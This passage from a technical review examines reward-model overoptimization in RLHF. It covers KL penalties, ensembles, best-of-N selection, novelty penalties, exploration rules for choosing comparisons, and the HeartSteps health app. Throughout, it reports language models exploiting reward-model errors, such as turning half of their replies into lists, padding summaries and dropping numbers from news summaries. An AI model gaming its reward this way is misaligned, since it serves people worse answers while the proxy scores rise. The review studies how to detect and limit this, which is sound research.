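A weight of 1 improves the answers, but a weight of 0.25 makes them much worse. The developer sees only the proxy score, which improves all the way down the table. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the reward lost by using a proxy grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/τ. The misleading answers in the example have an error of 6, which multiplies their probability relative to the other answers by e^(6/τ), or about 400 at τ = 1 and 26 billion at τ = 0.25.

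The penalty gives strong protection only against rare answers. If the reference model gives an answer once in a million times, always giving it adds 13.8 nats of KL divergence. A common fault adds far less. If 8% of the reference model's answers are lists, writing a list every time adds only 2.5 nats, less than best-of-64 selection does. The penalty is the same whether the lists are harmless or useless, because it depends only on how far the probabilities move.

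Gao and colleagues found an even more limited benefit. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at the same divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Combining several reward models

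A second safeguard is an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in some random detail of their training. Where they disagree, at least some of them must be wrong, so developers can treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores of five models:

- the mean
- the minimum
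- the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Taking the minimum score across the reward models prevents overoptimization as long as at least one model's score for the answer is not too high. Taking the mean is not pessimistic, since one model's score can be far too high and still raise the average.

Their set-up resembled that of Gao and colleagues, with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. They trained the five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they also reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

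In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 answers, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimization, but averaging the reward models did when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average result of using one reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Four or five models gave most of the benefit.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The pessimistic rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, which had no noticeable effect on quality. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final score substantially. When the labels were noisy, the variance among the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold during training on their mean, but only by about 20% during training with the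 variance penalty. This suggests that training on the mean moved the language model towards answers that only some of the reward models overrated, and that the pessimistic rules helped by discouraging such answers.

### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human judgements. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed. For each task, they made five reward models from each language model, giving 25 per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and writing news summaries that agree with the article.

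The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On the Reddit task, the largest averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models built on different language models picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Their disagreement increased as reinforcement learning moved the answers away from the training data. Standard accuracy tests are therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will behave once a system searches for high scores.

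Ensembles worked better when their reward models were more varied. In one comparison, a larger reward model scored Reddit summaries selected by best-of-N against ordinary ones. The selected summary scored higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used to select it, 87.3% with the mean score of five reward models built on the same language model, and 90% with the mean of five built on different language models. Pessimism added little, since taking the mean score usually did best or nearly best, and taking the minimum generally did worse than the alternatives.

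In reinforcement learning, the ensembles failed whenever all their members made the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five such cases:

- In conversations, about half of the replies became lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries became much shorter.
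- News summaries left out numbers, which made them vaguer and so less likely to contradict the article.

No way of combining scores can correct an error that every model in an ensemble makes. If ten models all score a list at 1 and its true value is −1, the mean and the minimum are both 1 and the variance is zero. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the spread of an ensemble's scores tends to reflect uncertainty about borderline cases but understates it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

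Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove both halves of this result. If the models' errors average out to zero, training on a large enough ensemble gives nearly the same result as training on the true reward, but shared errors remain however many models there are. For example, if every model's error has the same variance and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models removes 40% of the error variance, and averaging infinitely many removes only 50%.

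Much of the disagreement between the two experiments may come from their different data. Coste and colleagues used labels from another reward model, whereas human annotators may have systematic tastes, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, that every reward model learns and exaggerates. Coste and colleagues also built each ensemble on one language model, which makes the members less varied, so their success probably doesn't depend on unusually diverse members.

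Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the minimum also depends on arbitrary constants in the reward models' scores. Comparisons identify only differences in score, so each model can add its own constant to the scores of all the answers to a prompt. If one model scores two answers at 10 and 9, and another scores them at 0 and 1, the minimum takes both scores from the second model and ignores the first. To prevent this, they trained every model to keep the average of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

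### Using one sampled reward model

None of these experiments tests posterior sampling directly, by drawing one reward model, optimising against it, collecting feedback and drawing again. The closest comparison is the single-model baseline from Coste and colleagues, who optimised against each of their five models separately and averaged the results. If the five models represent equally likely hypotheses about what people want, this average is the expected result of drawing one hypothesis and acting on it. The ensembles did as well as this baseline or better. In Eisenstein and colleagues' Reddit test, the same comparison gave 85.3% for a random draw and 90% for the ensemble mean.

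This is to be expected when nobody provides further feedback. Drawing a new reward model at every training step wouldn't help much either. The training objective is linear in the reward, so on average these draws would move the language model in the same direction as training on the mean score would.

### One formula for the ensemble rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a paper from June 2026, derive the main ensemble rules from a single expression. They treat the reward r of an answer as uncertain and replace it with an effective reward:

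effective reward = ±β × ln E[exp(±r/β)].

Here β is the KL penalty weight, called τ above. The plus signs give an optimistic value and the minus signs a pessimistic one.

The pessimistic version describes a contest with an imaginary adversary. The adversary may replace the system's beliefs about r with worse ones, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two sets of beliefs. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach. With a very large β, changing the beliefs is too expensive and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, changing them becomes free and the result is the minimum. If the beliefs are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes

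μ ± σ²/(2β),

so the pessimistic version is Coste and colleagues' variance penalty with a weight of 1/(2β).

Suppose ten reward models judge one answer, and eight score it 1 while two score it −1. The mean is 0.6, the variance is 0.64 and the minimum is −1. At β = 0.5, the exact pessimistic value is

−0.5 × ln(0.8 × e^(−2) + 0.2 × e^2) = −0.5 × ln(1.586) = −0.23.

In effect, the adversary raises the probability of the low score from 20% to 93%. The normal approximation gives 0.6 − 0.64/1 = −0.04.

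| β | Exact pessimistic value | Normal approximation | Exact optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.04 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 | 0.98 |

At β = 0.1 the approximation falls far below −1, the lowest score that any of the models gave. (These figures divide by ten to get the variance. Hahami and colleagues divide by nine, as statisticians do when estimating from a sample, which changes the last two approximations to −0.11 and −2.96.)

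The approximation also penalizes disagreement about how good an answer is as if it were disagreement about whether the answer is bad. Suppose eight models score another answer 0.2 and two score it 2.2. The mean and variance are again 0.6 and 0.64, so at β = 0.5 the variance-penalized score is −0.04, while the exact value is 0.31. If every model scored a dull alternative 0.1, using the variance penalty would mean choosing the dull answer even though all ten models score it lower.

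Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default, because small ensembles give poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of 71% with five models and normally distributed scores.

Hahami and colleagues' suggestion to set the strength of pessimism from the KL penalty is harder to accept. With Coste and colleagues' KL weight of 0.01, the formula would give the variance a weight of 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used 0.1 in one of their reinforcement learning runs. With the exact formula, a β of 0.01 is practically the same as taking the minimum, which is −0.98 for the first answer in the example. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the weights on the KL penalty and on pessimism have different purposes and need not be equal.

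The formula doesn't determine whether to be optimistic or pessimistic either. The optimistic version comes from assuming that an answer is "optimal" with probability proportional to exp(r/β) and then averaging over uncertainty about r. Maximising expected reward minus a KL penalty, by contrast, gives neither a bonus nor a deduction for uncertainty, because only the mean of r affects the result. The paper derives the exact formula but doesn't test on language models whether it works better than the older rules.

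The result also depends on how well the models' disagreement reflects their actual errors. Hahami and colleagues note that the usual training method records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label, which makes reward models worse at expressing confidence. They suggest training on graded preferences instead.

### Choosing the best of many answers

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses why best-of-N selection gets worse when N is too large. It measures the reward model's error by its root mean square, ε, over the answers that the reference model normally gives. ε can be small even when the reward model is badly wrong about a rare answer. With ε = 0.01, for example, the reward model could overrate one answer in 10,000 by a full point and be right about all the others. Best-of-N selection will pick such an answer if it is drawn and has the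 highest score. The chance of drawing one is 0.1% when N is 10 and 63% when N is 10,000.

For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected loss compared with a good policy is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most

C/N + √N × ε.

C measures coverage and is large when the reference model rarely gives the answers that the good policy would. A larger N reduces the first term by making a good answer more likely to be among the candidates, but it also lets more of the reward model's mistakes affect which answer is selected. The best N gives a loss of about (Cε²)^(1/3), while the lower limit for any method is proportional to √C × ε. With C near 1 and ε = 0.01, the loss is about 0.05 and the lower limit is about 0.01. Best-of-N can match the lower limit if the reference model covers every good answer well, which is a much stricter condition than covering them well on average.

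Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, stops a high score from multiplying an answer's probability without limit. It works in three steps:

1. The system draws N answers and uses their scores to calculate a threshold.
2. It goes through a series of answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds the threshold. It never accepts answers below the threshold.
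3. It returns the first answer it accepts.

This amounts to replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which grows faster as an answer becomes more common than it was under the reference model. For example, suppose half of the reference model's answers score 0.2 and 49.9% score 0.6, and these scores are accurate. The other 0.1% score 1, but their true value is 0.

| Method | Scores 0.2 | Scores 0.6 | Scores 1, worth 0 | Average true value |
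|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.40 |
| Best of 10 | 0.1% | 99% | 1% | 0.59 |
| Best of 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.2 | 12% | 87% | 1.3% | 0.55 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.05 | 0% | 14% | 86% | 0.09 |
| Chi-squared penalty, weight 0.05 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0.59 |

The chi-squared penalty eliminates the poor answers without making the worthless ones common, which a KL penalty cannot do in this example. Best-of-10 selection does just as well, but only because 10 happens to be the right value of N. With InferenceTimePessimism, the developer still has to choose the weight of the penalty, but can then increase N without weakening the guarantee.

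The experiments agree with this. Huang and colleagues used mathematics and chemistry questions, four reward models and N = 8,192. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics problems by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also somewhat favoured InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues used its best penalty weight but kept best-of-N at a fixed, very large N. InferenceTimePessimism therefore protects against a poor choice of N, but there is only weak evidence that it improves on best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

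### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it penalises all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. They measure unfamiliarity separately for each answer. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on a language model's ordinary answers. The network's predictions are worse on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from each answer's score. Researchers on exploration add the same quantity as a bonus to encourage a system to try new things.

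Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, with the number of answers per question, N, going up to 512. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Novelty penalty alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
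| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty reduced overoptimization on all three sets, but on the two harder ones, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. This result supports caution about a reward model outside its training data, but also shows that subtracting a penalty from a bad score may not be enough. On BigBench-Hard, the combined method still lost 7.5 points between its best N and N = 512.

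Part of the benefit seems to come from the penalty favoring solutions in the required format. In one example, the solution that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and didn't present its answer in that format. The penalty moved it down to 996th and raised a short, correct solution in the required format from 976th to first. Familiarity is a useful guide here because a correct solution to a school problem usually looks like other solutions.

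The prediction error is not a calibrated measure of uncertainty. Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely, but they also became too good at predicting them for unfamiliar answers. Their accuracy at selecting answers peaked at about 80%, compared with 82% to 83% for the best of the simpler predictors. Using a random network's features instead of the reward model's also made the method much less effective. A developer therefore cannot treat the penalty as the probability or size of a mistake, and has to find a suitable weight for it by testing.

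Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply a similar idea during reinforcement learning. They train a reward model to discard information that doesn't help to predict human preferences. In its internal representation, answers that exploit the reward model are outliers compared with the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues observed this pattern across four language models and 15 datasets, using GPT-4 to identify the exploitative answers. Their method penalises an answer according to its distance from those earlier answers, and they prove that this is equivalent to a form of pessimism within that representation. They argue that it leaves the language model more freedom than a KL penalty, which constrains the probability of each word or word fragment. They also use the share of outliers as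 a warning sign, which could help a developer decide when to stop training.

However, penalties on individual answers can miss changes in how often a chatbot gives a particular kind of answer. A single list is an ordinary reply, so a novelty penalty may do nothing to stop a chatbot from turning half of its replies into lists. A KL penalty does discourage that change, but only weakly, because lists were already fairly common.

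The opposite mistake is to reject something good because it is new. The mathematics tests are a poor measure of this risk because each question has one correct answer and most good solutions look alike. People want more varied things from an assistant, and a novelty penalty counts against new responses whether or not people would welcome them. The most cautious mentor-based agents have the same limitation. New comparisons could change this, but a larger ensemble or a better penalty weight would not.

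## Language model studies of which answers to show human raters

Developers can use penalties and ensembles to be cautious with the comparisons they already have. If they can collect more, they must also decide which answers to show raters. In an ordinary bandit problem, a system tries one action and observes its reward. With comparisons, the system must choose two answers and a rater reports only which is better, so what the system learns depends on both.

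### Why some comparisons reveal little

Suppose a poor answer has a score of 0, a good one 6 and a slightly better one 7. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters prefer the good answer to the poor one 99.75% of the time, and the better answer to the poor one 99.91% of the time. It takes about 11,000 comparisons with the poor answer to separate these two percentages by two standard errors. If raters compare the good and better answers directly, they choose the better one 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough.

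When one answer is far better than the other, a tiny error in the predicted choice can correspond to a large error in the score. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute a weakness of earlier methods to this effect. The guarantees for those methods require a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and that range is large for any question with one clearly correct answer.

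The system also learns little from a rater's choice between two nearly identical answers. Suppose an ensemble of reward models predicts, on average, that raters will choose the first answer half the time. If every model predicts 50%, the system learns nothing from the choice. If half of the models predict 90% and the other half 10%, a single choice raises the probability of one group from 50% to 90%. The system therefore needs a measure of its uncertainty, as well as a best guess, to find informative pairs.

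### Optimism without confidence bounds

Optimism normally requires an upper confidence bound, which is extremely hard to construct for a large neural network. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, bias the estimated rewards instead. Their method, VPO, chooses the scores r that minimise

misfit to the comparisons − s × α × V(r).

V(r) is the highest value of expected score minus KL penalty that any language model could reach if r were correct, and α sets the strength of the bias. The method favours reward functions with high V(r) when s = +1, which is optimism, and those with low V(r) when s = −1, which is pessimism. Cen and colleagues use s = +1 when raters can label new answers and s = −1 when the record of labels is fixed.

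Adding 10 to every score would raise V(r) by 10 without changing the fit to the comparisons. To prevent this, Cen and colleagues require the average score to be zero for answers from a fixed "calibration" policy. Suppose the inbox assistant's reference model chooses the familiar way and the summary equally often, the familiar way is the calibration answer, and raters have split two against two. With τ = 1 and no bias, the trained model sends the summary 50% of the time. With α = 1, it sends the summary 67% of the time under the optimistic sign and 40% under the pessimistic one. After 400 evenly split comparisons, both figures are within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, so the bias shrinks with more evidence, much as a confidence bound tightens.

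VPO needs no separate reward model because it builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model directly to the comparisons. In DPO, an answer's score is, up to a constant, τ times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its reference probability. With this score, the optimistic version of VPO lowers the probability of the calibration answers, and the pessimistic version raises it.

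Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at a similar one-line addition to DPO in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. Their method, XPO, compares an answer from the current model with one from the reference model, and lowers the probability of the reference answers. They also proved that sampling both answers from the current model without the added term can fail. If the reference model almost never gives the best answer, there is a constant probability that the system stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable value for ½ × exp(1/(8τ)) rounds. With τ = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

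XPO avoids this exponential dependence on 1/τ, but its guarantee contains the factor e^(2R), where R is the range of rewards. Raising R from 1 to 3 multiplies the bound by at least about 55, so getting back to the bound for R = 1 takes at least about 3,000 times as many comparisons.

The first experiment was also inconclusive. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval after three rounds of training with XPO, compared with 27.3 after the same procedure without the bonus. Xie and colleagues warn that repeated training runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain the improvement.

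### Pairs that miss the uncertainty

An optimistic rule finds answers that might be good, but comparing them doesn't always resolve the uncertainty that made them attractive. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example in which VPO fails. In inbox terms, the familiar way is worth 1 and two untested styles of summary are each worth 0. If VPO measures scores relative to the familiar way, both summaries are highly uncertain, so it favours both. It then draws both answers from the current model, so raters repeatedly compare one summary with the other, which doesn't show whether either is better than the familiar way.

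Li and Yan prove that the system has at least a 16% chance of staying at least 0.5 below the best value for ½ × exp(R/τ) rounds. If R is ten times τ, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Comparing each new answer with one from the reference model, as XPO does, fails for a different reason. In the second example, the reference model nearly always gives a worthless answer, while the two best answers are worth R and R − 2. Both almost always beat the worthless one, so the comparisons don't show which is better. The system gives each about half the time and, with a weak KL penalty, loses about 1 in value per answer. If the reference model gives each good answer once in κ times, then with probability at least 1 in 64 this failure lasts for κ or e^R/2 rounds, whichever is smaller. Li and Yan designed both examples to be hard, so the examples are weak evidence about typical performance, but they prove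 that no better analysis could remove the exponential terms from these methods' guarantees.

### Improving the comparison answer

Chen and colleagues replace the fixed reference with a comparison model that improves over time, as do Li and Yan. In Chen and colleagues' method, POPO, the bonus is for a high predicted chance of beating the comparison model rather than a high score. The full version keeps the comparison model fixed for a block of rounds, then replaces it with the newly trained model. If an answer is at most 1 point better than the comparison answer, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability. Larger differences become rare as the comparison model improves, and the required number of comparisons grows only polynomially with R.

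Li and Yan compare an answer from the newest model with one from the previous version. Their regret bound grows as T^((τ+1)/(τ+2)) over T rounds and depends only polynomially on the number of actions and the range of rewards. With τ = 0.02 this is close to √T, and with τ = 1 it is T^(2/3). They conjecture that the exponential terms can't be removed without somewhat slower learning. Their proof covers a bandit problem without prompts, so it doesn't address how a model generalises from one question to another.

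Posterior sampling also has a guarantee when the feedback consists of comparisons. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, prove Bayesian regret of order √T for a version that compares the behaviour of a newly sampled policy with that of an older one. They assume the system knows the prior and the truth is among its hypotheses. The bound also depends on a constant that is large when choices barely respond to changes in the reward difference. The paper gives this constant as 2 for the Bradley-Terry model, which seems to be a mistake. By the paper's definition, the constant is at least 1 divided by the slope of the choice curve at the largest possible reward difference. If that difference is 10, the constant is at least about 22,000, so the bound still depends exponentially on the range of rewards.

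Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a larger bonus to pairs of answers unlike those already compared. Their method, DEPO, describes each pair by 512 numbers derived from the language model's internal activity. If many earlier comparisons resemble a new pair, its measured novelty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of their number.

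They present a regret bound meant to be tighter when the comparisons are diverse, but it can improve on the general bound only in constants or logarithmic factors. Its exploration term is proportional to √(dT/γ), where d is the number of features and γ measures diversity, whereas the general bound has d√T. The proof limits each feature vector to a length of 1, so γ cannot exceed 1/d, and at that value the two terms are equal. Both bounds also still grow exponentially with the scale of rewards.

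The experiments give better support for the method. The table shows results after three rounds of training, with a Llama 3 model in the first two columns and a model trained on programming problems in the last.

| Method | AlpacaEval score | Win rate on held-out prompts | Medium-difficulty code problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 36.1 | 72.5% | 14.5% |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9% | 15.2% |
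| POPO | 40.1 | 73.2% | 15.0% |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1% | 18.8% |

Most of the gain came from training on new comparisons rather than from the bonus. The original Llama model scored 10.2 on AlpacaEval. DPO without a bonus added 26 points, and the best bonus added another 5. The win rates differ by less than 2 points, and the same reward model supplied the training labels and judged the winners.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the pairs of answers. The final average reward was 0.21 when both answers came from the current model and −2.63 when one came from the previous model and the other from the reference model, although the win rates were close. This is consistent with the criticism that comparisons with the reference model are too easy. Drawing both answers from the current model worked well here, even though proofs show that it can fail in awkward cases.

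### Double Thompson sampling

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared several rules for choosing pairs. For each prompt, the language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate answers, and a rule selected two for a simulated rater. The reward models learned from the rater's choices, while the language model stayed the same. There were four rules:

- Passive exploration shows two answers sampled from the language model.
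- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model and favours answers with high predicted scores.
- Infomax selects the pair for which an ensemble's predictions of the rater's choice vary most.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one reward model from the ensemble and takes its favourite answer, then draws again until it finds a different favourite.

The last rule applies posterior sampling twice, so both answers usually have some chance of being the best. If 30 draws do not produce a different favourite, the rule picks the second answer at random.

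Dwaracherla and colleagues tested each learned reward model by using it to pick the best of 100 answers to each of 2,048 new prompts. The simulated rater then compared the chosen answers with ordinary answers from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling did best, and needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the result of 30,000 passive ones. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind.

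Infomax can waste comparisons. Suppose six of ten reward models rank answer A first and predict that it beats B 65% of the time, while the other four rank B first and predict 35%. All ten rank C and D below both, but five predict that C beats D 90% of the time and five predict 10%. The variance across the models' predictions is about 0.02 for A against B and 0.16 for C against D. Infomax therefore selects C and D for comparison, although neither result would change which answer the system gives. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B. Early in training, almost any information about preferences may be useful, which could explain infomax's strong start.

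Double Thompson sampling also depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The ensemble predicted individual choices about as well as a single reward model but predicted combinations of choices much better, which is evidence that its members' disagreement reflected real uncertainty. On one prompt, the simulated rater preferred the first of two answers 57.5% of the time. Double Thompson sampling at some points predicted a preference for the second answer, but its confidence interval still included a preference for the first, and its prediction recovered. Boltzmann exploration still predicted the wrong preference after 40,000 comparisons.

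### The Google DeepMind data-efficiency result

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported a larger experiment that also updated the language model. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and 200,000 training prompts. The system repeats four steps:

1. The current language model writes 16 candidate answers to each of 64 prompts.
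2. An ensemble of 100 reward models predicts the rater's choice for each of the 120 possible pairs per prompt.
3. The system sends the rater the pair with the greatest variance in these predictions.
4. The rater's choices update the reward models, which then guide an update of the language model.

The ensemble members share most of their network, so the extra parts add less than 5% to the number of parameters. In one example, the task was to classify the sentiment of a passage about water in food as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

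With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched offline training on 200,000 labels. The offline method collected all its comparisons on the original model's answers, then trained a reward model and then the language model. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore comes both from choosing better pairs and from updating both models as labels arrive. Online training with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline training.

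Asghari and colleagues also prevented a collapse they saw in earlier online methods, whose performance rose for a while and then fell sharply. They did this without lowering the learning rate, by adding a small positive number, an "affirmative nudge", to the training signal for an answer. That signal is the answer's predicted chance of beating another answer, minus one half. With a nudge of 0.02, an answer with a 40% chance of winning would get a signal of −0.08 instead of −0.10.

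The reported 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. The curves predict that the new method with 1 million labels would match offline training with 1 billion, which is 5,000 times as many as the offline experiment used. They also assume that the win rate keeps approaching 100%. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, every method levelled off, probably because the reward models had limited capacity. Asghari and colleagues train far more of the network, so their system may improve for longer, but they have no data at the scale of the prediction.

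Asghari and colleagues call their method information-directed, but it maximises variance instead of minimising the ratio of squared expected regret to information gain. It doesn't penalise showing poor answers, and information about two poor answers can count as much as information about the best ones. In this respect it is the same as the infomax rule that lost to double Thompson sampling in 2024. It may have succeeded in 2026 because the candidates came from a language model that kept improving, so poor answers became rarer. The 2026 experiment didn't include double Thompson sampling, so it can't show which rule is better in this setting.

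### What a simulated rater can reveal

The rater in the 2026 experiment was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. It supplied the training labels and also scored the results on 1,000 new prompts, so the gains measure how quickly the system learned the reward model's preferences. Testing on new prompts shows whether that learning carries over to other questions, but not whether people would agree with the scores.

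This design can detect overoptimization of the learned reward models. If the language model exploits their mistakes, its score from the simulated rater should fall, as the gold score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The collapse of the earlier online methods may be an example. But the design cannot detect when the language model exploits the simulated rater's own mistakes. If this rater favours confident answers even when they are wrong, a more efficient learner would become overconfident after fewer labels, and its win rate would rise.

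The size of such errors is unknown. In the 2024 experiment, the simulated rater matched recorded human choices about 75% of the time. Some of the mismatch reflects disagreement among people, but the rest may include systematic mistakes that a language model could learn to exploit.

The results on code problems avoid this difficulty because the tests each program passed determined the preferences. These results are good evidence that exploration can find better answers when feedback is accurate, but they do not show whether raters' choices accurately reflect what people want.

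Selecting pairs by disagreement can also miss mistakes that all the members of an ensemble share, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with lists. If all 100 reward models overrate lists to the same degree, their predictions don't vary, so the system sends other pairs to the rater and may never discover the error. A developer could guard against shared mistakes by reserving some comparisons for randomly chosen pairs, though this would make learning somewhat less efficient.

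More efficient exploration could still make training safer. If 20,000 comparisons can produce the same results as 200,000, developers can spend ten times as much on each one within the same budget, including on checks by experts. This will matter more as answers become harder to judge. Asghari and colleagues expect some comparisons to become too difficult for people to make without help from AI.

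### Exploring on raters and exploring on users

When exploration happens before release, a bad answer reaches only a rater, who can reject it. Raters may find harmful answers unpleasant to read, but losses during training otherwise matter little, and the main concern is the simple regret of the released model. A rule that ignores the immediate losses from poor answers is therefore reasonable.

The developer also doesn't have to release the model used for exploration. Cen and colleagues' method switches between optimism and pessimism by changing the sign of one term. This suggests using optimism to collect comparisons and pessimism to train the final model on them, although the paper analyses the two settings separately.

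Applying the same rule to users is riskier, because the most informative pair often contains two conflicting answers. This may be harmless if the question is about the sentiment of a passage. But if a user asks about the dose of a medicine, at least one of the answers is wrong, and the user may choose a wrong answer long before its effects appear. Asghari and colleagues also suggest extending their method to AI agents, whose actions have delayed consequences. An email assistant could safely show its user two draft replies, but it could not send both to a colleague to find out which worked better.

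## Records of adaptive systems used on people

Designers of health apps have had to decide how much exploration to impose on the people they want to help. HeartSteps is a smartphone app that encourages people to walk more. In its first trial, a six-week study of 37 healthy but inactive adults, the app had five chances a day to send an activity suggestion and used each one with 30% probability. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that by day 29 the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the walking suggestions. People had probably got used to them. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) gives this as a reason HeartSteps cannot explore freely, since too many suggestions burden people and can make them give up on the app.

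### How HeartSteps counted the burden on its users

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm for the next trial, which replaced the fixed 30% with a form of posterior sampling. The participants had mildly raised blood pressure. The reward was the logarithm of the number of steps a person took in the 30 minutes after each decision. The algorithm estimated how much a suggestion would add to this reward, given the person's location, use of the app, recent activity and recent suggestions. It learned separately about each participant and updated its posterior every night.

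Ordinary posterior sampling would send a suggestion with the posterior probability that its benefit is above zero. HeartSteps used a higher bar:

P(send) = P(benefit > η),

where η estimates how much a suggestion now would reduce the person's activity later. If the estimated benefit has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the algorithm sends a suggestion 84% of the time with η = 0 and 31% of the time with η = 0.15.

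The estimate of η depended on a running "dosage". At each decision time, the algorithm multiplied the previous dosage by 0.95 and added 1 if the app had sent anything since the last decision. About half of a suggestion's contribution therefore remained after 14 decision times, or nearly three days. In simulations based on the first trial, this algorithm earned more total reward than ordinary posterior sampling for 29 of 37 simulated participants. It was also better protected against errors in its model of people's normal activity, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from accounting for burden.

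Some choices were fixed in advance rather than learned. If the phone's sensors suggested that a person was driving, the app could not send anything, regardless of the algorithm's estimates.

### Why the probabilities had limits

Liao and colleagues kept the probability of sending a suggestion between 10% and 80% for two reasons. People's responses change, and an algorithm that settled permanently on one choice could miss the change. The limits also let researchers use the data afterwards to estimate how a different policy would have performed. For that estimate, they can weight each recorded choice by up to 1 divided by its probability. A choice with a probability of 1% could then count 100 times, and a few such choices could dominate the result. With a minimum of 20%, no choice would count more than five times.

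These limits disadvantage the current participant, while much of the benefit goes to researchers and later users. With a 20% minimum and five decisions a day, the app sends an average of one suggestion a day to somebody who never benefits from them. In a pilot with eight people, one participant's estimated benefit fell below zero, but the probability of sending stayed between 20% and 40%, which Liao and colleagues thought was probably too high. Another participant responded well until about 10 July, then less well, but the algorithm did not send noticeably fewer suggestions until 16 July.

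On average, the eight people took 125 more steps in the half hour after a decision time than they had in the week before they installed the app. This comparison had no control group, and other features of the app could have increased their activity.

### Whether HeartSteps learned about individuals

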